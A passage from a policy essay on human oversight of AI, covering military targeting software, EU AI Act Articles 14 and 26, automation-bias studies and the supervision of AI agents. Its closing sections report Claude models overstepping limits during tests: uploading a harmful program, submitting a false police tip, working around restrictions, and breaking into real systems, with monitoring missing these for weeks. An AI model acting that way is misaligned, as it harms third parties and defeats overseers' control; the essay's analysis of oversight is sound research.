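If Bloomberg's sources are right, a longer look at the recommendation might not have saved the school, because an officer who checks a target against the same outdated record will find the same wrong label. Somebody needed to consult a different source, such as a recent image of the site or a specialist whose job was to look for schools. Similarly, in the F/A-18 shootdown, several people confirmed a mistake without using any new information that could have exposed it.

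Faster intelligence also gives pilots a much better chance of avoiding an attack. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command, quoted by the Washington Institute, credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. But faster targeting doesn't necessarily spare civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the AI was introduced, although that alone doesn't show that the software caused the rise.

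Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said armies use the systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

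### How approval takes a system outside the definition

Paragraph 25 of the Geneva text doesn't cover a system that can't fire until a person approves the target, however brief the approval. Both critics and users describe Lavender and Maven as systems of this kind, so the two seem to fall outside the paragraph.

The Geneva measures on target types, duration and area would probably apply to a Patriot battery, which protects soldiers from missiles, if its automatic mode can complete an engagement by itself. They would not apply to the software that helped to select almost all of 13,000 targets in Iran.

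The US directive has a similar gap. It exempts from senior review weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and software that only recommends targets isn't a weapon. A supplier's restrictions can leave the same gap. The Washington Institute describes Anthropic's Claude as a reasoning layer inside Maven. Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons wouldn't by itself rule out that use if a human approves the strikes.

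### Does the law regulate the wrong thing?

Critics can argue that the legal line depends on a person's place in the process, when it should depend on whether that person can change the result. The Geneva measures would apply to a munition that a commander releases for 20 minutes over recently checked fields, but not to software that gives an officer a new name to approve every 20 seconds. Governments can also easily avoid the rules on autonomous weapons by having their armies add an approval button and assign someone to press it.

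Campaigners for meaningful human control never meant to accept a person simply approving an AI system's suggestions. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* says the word "meaningful" reflects broad agreement that such approval isn't sufficient. But requiring meaningful control in a treaty on autonomous weapons would not help if the treaty didn't cover the system.

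The reply is that the duties of precaution already bind the approving officer, who must do what is feasible to verify the target and can't delegate that duty to a database. In a paper summarised by Project Ploughshares, the Canadian lawyer Leah West argues that military AI can fit within existing law. In her view, commanders who depend on decision-support systems could face criminal liability, so they need more than a basic understanding of the technology. She also argues that they should not use a system when its use might break the law, even if that puts their own forces at greater risk.

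This reply is right that the duty applies to the use of recommendation systems, but the duty is less convincing as a safeguard. It requires only feasible checks, and an officer with 180 names to review in an hour can say that further checks were impossible. The case would be stronger against the superior who set that pace, since the duty also covers those who plan attacks. Courts also judge a commander on the information available before the strike, so a confident but wrong recommendation may help the defence of the person who relied on it. War crimes trials usually require proof of intent, or at least recklessness, which is hard to establish against someone who honestly trusted the recommendation.

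Widening the definition of an autonomous weapon would create problems, because armies also use software to store intelligence, draw maps and schedule flights, and all of it can influence who gets attacked. The IDF's description of Lavender as a database suggests how a government would argue that its own system fell outside the definition. A separate rule on approval would avoid that argument, because it could apply whenever a person authorises an attack based on a machine's output, whatever the machine is called.

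Such a rule could require a check against at least one source that the software didn't use, a record of how long each review took and how many recommendations officers rejected, and a limit on the number of approvals per shift. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios that included surprises. An army could train its target officers in a similar way by adding known false targets to a training queue and counting how many they approve.

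## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the evidence on human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which means that people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop a system while it is in use. The rule applies whether the system acts or only advises, so it covers software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or matches faces even if a person makes every final decision.

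### Five abilities

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, begins by requiring that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively" for as long as they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. For example, software that controls the pumps in a waterworks probably needs closer oversight than software that marks school essays.

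Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseers must be able to do. The table applies them to a recruiter whose software ranks applicants.

| Ability | What it could mean for the recruiter | How oversight could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Knows that it handles foreign diplomas badly | Sees one vacancy at a time, so never notices the pattern |
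| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Has learnt that people tend to accept a ranking | Accepts it anyway |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 80 isn't an 80% chance of doing the job well | Doesn't know how reliable the score is for this job |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can invite an applicant whom the software ranked last | Never opens the applications at the bottom |
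| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Can halt the ranking | Has no reason to, because nothing looks wrong |

The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) concludes that the article requires a human to be able to override the system, but not to be present. The 1949 road convention takes the same approach to drivers.

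Article 14 does not expressly require evidence that overseers catch mistakes, but the word "effectively" gives a regulator some basis for objecting when they don't. If a company's overseers had approved every faulty output for a year, it would be hard to argue that people could effectively oversee the system.

The lawmakers also made the first ability easier to achieve. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, whereas the final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. This is more realistic, since even the engineers who build a large neural network don't fully understand it, but a regulator will have to decide how much understanding is proper.

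The NATO research team's account of control includes enough time to decide and act, but Article 14 never mentions time. A recruiter with four hours to review 400 ranked applications has 36 seconds for each. The recruiter could have all five abilities that Article 14 lists and still be unable to use them on most of the applicants.

### Two people for one face

Article 14 has one stricter rule, for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't specify whether a recommendation takes effect if nobody reviews it.

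If each of the two reviewers accepts a false match one time in five and their mistakes are independent, both accept it one time in 25. If they both rely on the confidence score on the screen, both could accept it close to one time in five, and the second check would add almost nothing. The operators who agreed in 2003 that a US Navy jet was a missile had this problem. The final wording improves on the 2021 proposal, which required two people but didn't include the word "separately".

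The rule need not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception because the police are the most obvious users of this technology, and they are not obviously better than others at judging its accuracy. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, cites a study by Fussey and Murray in which British police assumed that a facial recognition system correctly identified suspects three times as often as it did.

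Another provision covers part of the gap. When police use such a system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect, they generally need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority within 48 hours. They also must not take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely" on the system's output. Confirmation of the match by one officer might be enough to meet this condition, depending on how strictly a court interprets "solely".

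### The provider designs and the deployer staffs

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

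"Authority" is the most useful word in that list, because it excludes a trainee who would need a manager's permission to reject the software's advice. "Support" might include enough colleagues to share the work. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle.

Article 26 also contains a deeming clause, which treats a bank as having met its duty to monitor the system if it complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Bank supervisors know these rules well, so this saves duplicate paperwork. However, the rules may have little to do with whether a loan officer reads an application before accepting a score.

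Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the way the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The provider has to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the deployer controls much of what causes it, such as the caseload or pressure from managers to avoid delays. They also think the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce. A deployer can show that its recruiters attended a course on automation bias, but an inspector can't easily tell whether any of them remembered it after reviewing 300 applications.

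### Which systems, and from when

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which come in two groups. Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original AI Act, lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, policing and border control. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. This AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product also needs an outside assessment. The Act excludes systems that armed forces or national security agencies use exclusively for their own purposes, so Article 14 would not cover Lavender or Maven even if a European army bought them.

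Article 14 also doesn't apply directly to most vehicles, because the Act lists the EU laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ships in a separate part of Annex I. The EU is supposed to add corresponding requirements to those laws in due course. For now, the UN vehicle regulations matter much more to a driver.

No high-risk system has to comply with Article 14 yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026. The lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time.

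The Omnibus didn't change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26, but it changed how far they reach:

- Machinery moved to the part of Annex I where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by 2 August 2028.
- For other products, the Commission can limit Article 14 where a sector's own law protects people at least as well.
- Companies must "support" their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Article 26 still requires competence and training for overseers.

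Older systems may be exempt from the rules for high-risk systems. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the rules don't apply to it, and the company can keep selling copies. Tools meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such date for tools sold to private employers. This gives providers a reason to release a product before the rules start to apply and then avoid significant changes to its design.

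### A standard still in draft

Providers will be able to show compliance most easily by following a harmonised standard from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to comply. An authority would then have to show that the system falls short, so the experts who write the standard will largely decide what effective oversight means in practice. Engineers at WP.29 have a similar influence over the road conventions.

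CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), only on 7 August and accepted public comments until 7 October. The final version seems unlikely to appear before the end of the year.

The draft's table of contents is encouraging because it covers subjects that Article 14 leaves open. It has clauses on how quickly a person has to react, on overload, and on what to do when nobody could intervene in real time. It separates continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from review afterwards. For face matching, it covers how to keep the two reviewers independent. It also has clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, though how strict the tests are will matter far more than whether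 they are included.

The Commission is also writing guidelines. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that it opened a consultation on 19 May on a draft about which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Separate guidelines will cover the requirements themselves, and the Omnibus requires them to cover deployers' duties under Article 26. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published practical advice on oversight, which it intends to revise as the standards develop.

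### "Solely" automated, and "meaningful" involvement

The EU regulated automated decisions about people well before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

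The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole in Article 22 of the GDPR. If a clerk clicks "confirm" on each decision, the company can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated and that the article doesn't apply. European data protection authorities anticipated this and wrote in their guidance that a token review isn't enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

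The Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company might have had to explain the refusal, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

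The test in the judgment is how much the machine's output determined the result, regardless of who formally made the decision. This is a better test than checking whether a human was involved, but it is difficult to apply. A bank that rejects 98% of applicants with low scores surely draws strongly on the scores, but one that rejects 60% may also do so, or may have reached the same view from the applicants' bank statements.

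The United Kingdom has since put the idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations declaring particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not. A minister could use this power to rule that a clerk who just clicks "confirm" is not meaningfully involved, or to rule the opposite and protect a government department that employs such clerks. The Act makes the definition clearer but weakens the prohibition, because organisations can now take solely automated decisions more freely, as long as they provide safeguards and don't rely on sensitive data such as health records.

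Under both the GDPR and the British Act, adding a person to a decision can take it outside the special rules. The Geneva text on autonomous weapons has the same flaw, since it doesn't cover a system that waits for a person's approval. The AI Act doesn't have this problem. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because involving a person doesn't change what the system is for. An employer therefore can't avoid Article 14 by hiring someone to press a button. The human oversight still has to do some good, and there is a fair amount of evidence on whether it does.

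### What 1,411 professionals did with the advice

The Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment aimed directly at this question. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Earlier, 528 members of the public had played the applicants by adding up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and deciding how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained software on the results to predict who would do well.

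One version of the software, called generic, used gender and nationality in its predictions, while another, called fair, left them out. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from the generic software, the fair software or neither. They saw how much weight the software gave to each characteristic, and those with the generic version were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

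| Advice | Professionals | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair software | 474 | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic software | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the fair and the generic software about equally often. The generic version led them to switch from favouring women to favouring men, even though they could override it every time and had received a warning that comes close to meeting Article 14's awareness requirement.

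Yet they didn't follow the advice very closely. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its recommendation, and as a group they earned no more with the software than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

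People could largely ignore the advice and still pick up its prejudice, because a slight push in the same direction on every choice is enough. The professionals probably also reduced the prejudice. The generic software strongly favoured men, so an employer who let it decide alone would presumably have discriminated more than these professionals did. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is well supported, but the experiment doesn't show that oversight made no difference.

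The task was also artificial. Adding up numbers isn't much like a job, the average payment was about five or six euros, and nobody had to explain a choice to a rejected applicant. A real recruiter might be more careful, or might be under pressure from an employer to fill the vacancy quickly. Several themes in follow-up interviews with 13 participants pointed to the second possibility. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

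### Trusting too much and too little

Other hiring experiments have found much stronger effects. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened equally qualified applicants for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Some people were influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

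The difference from the Joint Research Centre's 55% is large. Wilson and colleagues gave people applicants of equal quality, so there was little reason to disagree with the software, whereas the European professionals saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and had opinions about all of these. People seem to defer more to software when they have no other basis for a decision. This is a problem for employers because close decisions between similar applicants are also the ones in which a biased ranking can affect the outcome without anyone noticing.

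The medical evidence is similar. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes they made with AI assistance. That percentage is a share of the mistakes that remained, so it doesn't show whether the software reduced the total. If the software cut a clinician's mistakes from 20 to 10, and about half of those 10 came from trusting it too much, patients would still be better off.

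*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment on this bias by Skitka and colleagues, which used a simulated flight task. People with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while people without one missed 3%. Those with the aid missed the events because they had stopped checking the instruments, not because the aid had given them wrong information.

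Overseers can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. Walter cites research by Stevenson and Doleac on American judges who received a computer's estimate of each defendant's risk of reoffending. If the judges had followed the estimates, they would have sent considerably fewer people to prison without making the public less safe. But some of the disagreement was about values. The judges were more lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend, because they considered them less to blame. The estimates didn't account for blame, so a judge who overrides one for that reason hasn't made a mistake, even though researchers may record it as one.

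Both kinds of mistake matter when deciding whether oversight is worth having. Let *a* be the share of the software's outputs that are right, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of its right outputs that the overseer spoils. Oversight improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

If the software is right 90% of the time and the overseer corrects half of its mistakes, the overseer improves overall accuracy only by wrongly overriding fewer than 5.6% of the right answers, or about one in 18. That is a demanding standard for someone with 36 seconds per application. Article 14 gives the overseer the power to override the software but doesn't require anyone to count how often overrides make the outcome worse.

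### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some prohibited solely automated decisions, some required that a person be able to override the software, and some demanded that human involvement be meaningful. The policies assume that people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but he found that the evidence doesn't support this.

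Green's second and more troubling point is that a government can make a doubtful algorithm seem acceptable by promising that a human will check it. If something goes wrong, the official who failed to override the algorithm takes the blame, even though the agency chose the software and the vendor built it. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the same shift of blame. *Humanwashing* (2026), which cites Green, names the practice more bluntly in its title.

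*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) reports that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they are told that a human takes part in the decision, but that humans often perform poorly as overseers. If both are true, telling the public about human oversight increases their trust more than the oversight improves the decisions.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. The AI Act requires much less. Public bodies and some private ones must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and the assessment must describe the oversight measures but doesn't have to show that they work.

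Green's worry that oversight would substitute for good software, however, fits the AI Act badly, because the Act also sets requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. Article 14 describes oversight as especially relevant to risks that persist despite those requirements. A provider can't lawfully sell an unreliable hiring tool and rely on the recruiter to catch its errors. But an authority with few staff may find it easier to confirm that the tool has an override button than to investigate how accurate it is. Weak enforcement could then let oversight legitimise unreliable tools, as Green describes.

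### When overseers did help

Some of the best evidence for human overseers comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there see a software-generated risk score when they decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told the workers about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had their own grounds for doubting the score. The Patriot crews had almost no such grounds, and that difference seems to matter more than training or willpower.

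*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when the human was the stronger partner, and worse when the AI was. People who are good at a task are presumably also better at knowing when to distrust advice about it. The average result alone is not a reason to reject oversight, because the comparison is with whichever partner turned out to be better, and an employer may not know in advance which that is.

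Oversight also depends on how work is organised. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) summarises research that divides the conditions for effective oversight into the system's design, the overseer's characteristics and the working environment. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women changed the working environment. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, AI first estimated the risk, then two radiologists read the scans with the highest risk and one read the rest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists in this group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The AI directed second readings to the scans where they were most likely to matter, so the radiologists didn't have to be more vigilant.

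A recruiter could work in a similar way, reviewing every application that the software ranks just below the cut-off, plus a random sample of the lowest-ranked, before seeing the scores. This would take the same four hours as skimming 400 applications and might catch many more mistakes.

Whether the law will require anything like this depends on how authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to much more expensive ones. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for hiring tools, with questions such as whether the interface reduces automation bias, whether more than one person reviews each case, and how staff learn to interpret the results. These questions are sensible, but an employer could answer all of them well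 without knowing whether its recruiters catch the tool's errors.

The more laborious method is to plant mistakes and count how many the overseers catch. If a company slips 50 wrong recommendations into the normal workload and its overseers catch 40, their true catch rate is probably between 69% and 91%. With 200 planted mistakes and the same share caught, the range shrinks to roughly 74% to 86%. The company would also have to count how many correct recommendations the overseers overturned, and make sure that no real applicant lost a job because of the test. This may be too much work for a small firm, but a provider with hundreds of customers could run the test once for each version of its product and publish the result. Deployers would then at least know what to expect from an overseer with the same screen, the same training and about as much time.

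## AI agents and the duty to monitor and stop

An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, with little human involvement. Software that ranks applicants leaves the recruiter to act on the ranking, whereas a hiring agent might read 300 applications, write to referees, reject 250 people by email and book interviews with the rest, all in one afternoon. Article 14 requires that a person be able to monitor such a system and stop it, but most of the emails may have gone out before that person looks at the screen.

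### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents meet the Act's broad definition of an AI system, but that an agent's intended use largely determines whether it is high-risk and so falls under Article 14. The hiring agent is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. An agent that writes and runs code for a software company usually isn't, even if it can delete the company's customer database.

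Many agents are general-purpose products that could do either job. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider consistently limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the rest of the material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider that advertises an agent for shortlisting job applicants therefore can't avoid the high-risk classification by prohibiting its use for hiring in the terms of service.

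Suppose the provider does properly exclude hiring from the agent's permitted uses, and a small firm uses it to screen applicants anyway. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must normally supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The small firm could then be legally required to design oversight into an agent it cannot redesign. This may discourage firms from misusing agents, but it does little for the applicants if a firm does so anyway.

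Agents outside the high-risk category are still subject to some regulation. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice lists loss of control as one of four risks they must always consider. But these duties concern the model and don't give the person who runs a coding agent any particular ability to monitor or stop it.

### Four hours of work, 1,440 actions

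If the hiring agent takes one action every ten seconds, it takes 1,440 in four hours. A supervisor who spent 30 seconds reviewing each would need 12 hours. Twenty agents running at once would take two actions every second, too many for anyone to read. The supervisor therefore has to monitor a selection or summary of what the agents do, and somebody has to decide what goes into it.

Interpreting the agent's behaviour is also difficult, because every step can look harmless. The agent might open an applicant's public profile, note that she is on parental leave, and later give her a lower score. A supervisor would have to connect the second step with the third, which might come an hour later. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that Article 14 requires documentation of the kind of reasoning an agent uses, including how it plans and selects tools. That would help, although an agent's written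 account of its reasons may leave out what lowered the score.

A recruiter can easily override a ranking by inviting someone else, but overriding an agent requires catching the action before it happens or undoing it later. Stopping the hiring agent halfway can also leave applicants treated unequally. It may have rejected 120 people under a rule that the supervisor now thinks is wrong, while another 130 who would have failed the same rule are still in the running. Article 14 requires that a system come to a halt in a safe state, and it is unclear what a safe state would be here. If the agent has already passed its shortlist to a second agent that books interviews, the supervisor has to find and stop that one too.

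An employer could require human approval of every action an agent takes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose, and the arithmetic supports that. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reads the article as requiring oversight matched to each individual action, and finds that no existing tool for controlling agents while they run can provide it. The article may not require that much. A fixed rule that the agent must ask for approval before rejecting someone, but not before opening a file, might suit the risks well enough, and ordinary software can enforce it.

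### Stopping is not reversing

Article 14 mentions the power to "reverse" a system's output. Reversing a credit score or a ranking means changing a database entry, but what reversal means for an agent depends on what the agent has done.

| What the agent did | What stopping it still prevents | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted a rejection | The sending of the email | Yes, by deleting the draft |
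| Deleted a file | Further deletions | Only if there is a backup |
| Sent a rejection | Further rejections | No, though the employer can apologise and invite the applicant after all |
| Published a program | Further publications | Someone can take the program down, but not undo what it did on computers that have run it |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes an example of the last case. During a security test, a Claude model uploaded a harmful program to a public software library, which it mistook for part of a simulation. The program stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems in that time. An hour would be a fast response by most standards of human oversight, but it was too slow to keep the program off those systems.

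Irreversible actions seem to be rare overall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, from customers who build agents on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, about 12 of an agent's 1,440 actions would be irreversible. But software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, and programmers routinely keep old versions of their files. The hiring agent's 250 rejections would make about 17% of its actions irreversible, so the average is a poor guide to the uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

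Engineers can make some actions reversible. Deleted files can go to a folder that empties after 30 days, and emails can wait in an outbox for an hour. A supervisor's right to stop the agent is much more useful during that hour than after it. The delay hardly matters for a rejection letter, but it would matter for an agent that answers customers locked out of their accounts.

### How people supervise agents now

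Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. The median turn, measured from when the agent started work to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. Among the longest turns, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, then fell somewhat. These figures predate several generations of more capable models, so the longest turns are probably much longer now.

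Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can change the settings to let it approve all its own actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users approve 93% of the permission prompts they receive, according to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

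If 95% of an agent's proposals are fine, a careful person will approve about that many, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading the prompts. It matters more whether the 7% that users refuse include the proposals that would have done damage, which can't be determined from the approval rate alone.

Anthropic's more favourable evidence is that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but Anthropic concedes that experienced users may just be attempting harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They evidently notice when their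 own work is going badly. This doesn't show that they would notice the agent harming somebody else, because an agent could, for example, send a harmful email to a stranger without causing any failure in the user's code.

The customers' agents had less human supervision on complex tasks, where it would be most useful. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes detected a human who wasn't there.

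Few other researchers have access to data like this. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in commercial use tend to be simple and to work under human supervision, and a 2025 study by Sarkar, which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. Sarkar's finding is consistent with the rise in automatic approval, but neither study shows how many harmful actions supervisors catch.

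Agents also stop by themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these pauses the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval before acting. Most of the pauses had little to do with danger. A supervisor does not have to watch continuously if the agent asks at the right moment, but this works only if the agent detects when something is doubtful.

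### Seventy-two days to find one form

In a test in the summer of 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out with nobody watching. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and, without asking, submitted a tip from a witness who didn't exist. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

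Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, while reviewing old test logs, and shut down the automated test the same day. It told the police on 7 October and published a report on 9 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) confirms that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. The police called the delay unacceptable.

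Anthropic therefore had full power to stop the test, and used it within a day of learning that it should. The record-keeping also worked, since the logs existed all along. But the power to stop was useless for the previous ten weeks because nobody had looked at the right log.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this case and several others, some of them on websites of American government agencies, and describes the real-world impact as minimal. The impact in Philadelphia was minimal only because the police's email system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Novaknown rightly points out that nothing on Anthropic's side had limited the damage. If the tip had got through, a detective might have spent a day looking for the witness, or someone might have told the victim's family about a new lead, and neither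 could have been undone.

Most of the behaviour in the report is what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In another test, Claude was told to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted the form because it expected one more confirmation page. A human assistant could easily make the same mistake. This is also a good reason not to rely on instructions alone, since a browser that couldn't submit forms would have prevented both errors.

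Finding such events afterwards takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case there, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts. Simple software picked out 9.2 million of these, and a Claude model read them. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about 153,000 hours to read the 9.2 million, or a year's work for 85 employees.

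Before publishing the October report, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a sensible default for a laboratory, but it is much harder to adopt for an employer whose agent's job is to send emails.

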